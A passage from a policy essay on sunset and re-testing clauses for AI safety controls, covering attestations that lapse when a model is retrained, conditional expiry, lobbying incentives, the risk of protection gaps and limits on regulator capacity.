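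A developer's signed attestation that it has red-teamed a model should expire more readily than its duty to red-team. The attestation could lapse when the developer retrains the model, connects it to new tools or removes a safeguard. The developer would then have to test the new version before relying on the attestation again. Minor updates should not trigger a new test, but the law would have to define which updates are minor, because a developer that writes its own definition can avoid most of the tests.

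A clause can also end a duty when circumstances change. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) distinguishes laws that expire on a date from those that expire when a condition occurs. For example, a law could stop requiring identity checks for access to a model once a freely downloadable model has the same dangerous abilities. The law would need to specify the tests and the body that decides, or firms would argue about whether the condition had occurred.

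### Objections to expiry and re-testing

Officials may renew a control out of habit. In January 2016, FinCEN issued a temporary order on cash purchases of expensive homes in Manhattan and Miami, and the agency was still renewing and extending such orders in 2025. The model clause makes habitual renewal harder by requiring a recent test result. A regulator that wanted to keep a weak control could still favor easy tests, so the tester should choose the test cases.

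Lawmakers may also renew a poor control because they fear having no control at all. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal and finds that it depends on the permanent policy that applies after expiry and whether key lawmakers can accept that policy, not on the temporary policy itself. If expiry would leave providers free to rent chips to anybody, lawmakers might vote to renew a check that catches nobody. A reasonable fallback, such as the temporary limits in the model clause, would make it easier for them to let a bad control expire.

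Each expiry also invites lobbying. If a control costs an industry $40 million a year, defeating a five-year renewal is worth about $200 million to that industry, and the vendors who sell the control have a similar interest in keeping it. The people it protects may not know about the vote. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which favours smaller government, complains that special interests have used sunset reviews to expand government, because the legislature feels it must pass the sunset bills. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* finds that reviews give a legislature bargaining power over agencies, which can be useful but serves a different purpose from testing controls.

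Lobbying can also bring out information. Gersen's example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, a temporary law under which the American government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. Groups that want an extension have a reason to tell lawmakers what they know, though they can choose what to leave out. An independent test gives lawmakers something to compare with the groups' claims.

Gaps in protection are a more serious danger. American rules once required high-risk chemical plants to guard against theft and attack and to screen staff for links to terrorism. In July 2023, the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the rules, but a senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The rules lapsed even though nobody had shown that they were useless, and Congress had still not restored them two years later. Where the harm could be grave, a missed vote should therefore trigger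 a fallback rather than remove all protection.

Firms may object that they can't plan around rules that might end. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, accepts some temporary uncertainty because laws that keep up with society provide more certainty in the long run. This argument is more convincing if firms know the conditions in advance. A provider could reasonably invest in an identity check if the law stated the pass level and allowed time for repairs. It would have more reason to hesitate if politicians could cancel the duty a week before it began.

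Regulators may also lack the staff to run the tests. FinCEN missed its deadlines for reviewing bank reports, and Australia's immigration department estimated that it would have to start remaking its largest instruments two years before they expired. A levy on providers could pay for testers, and lawmakers could reserve the full clause for controls that are expensive or guard against grave harm. Minor paperwork requirements could expire after five years unless someone made a case for keeping them.

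The law must still specify what happens when the regulator doesn't test a control on time. If a minor control lapses, the provider saves money and the public loses little. But if a control against catastrophe lapses whenever a test is missed, its opponents can remove it by cutting the regulator's budget. For such a control, the duty should stay in force after a missed test, the provider should be allowed to pay for a tester it didn't choose, and the regulator should have to explain the delay to the legislature.
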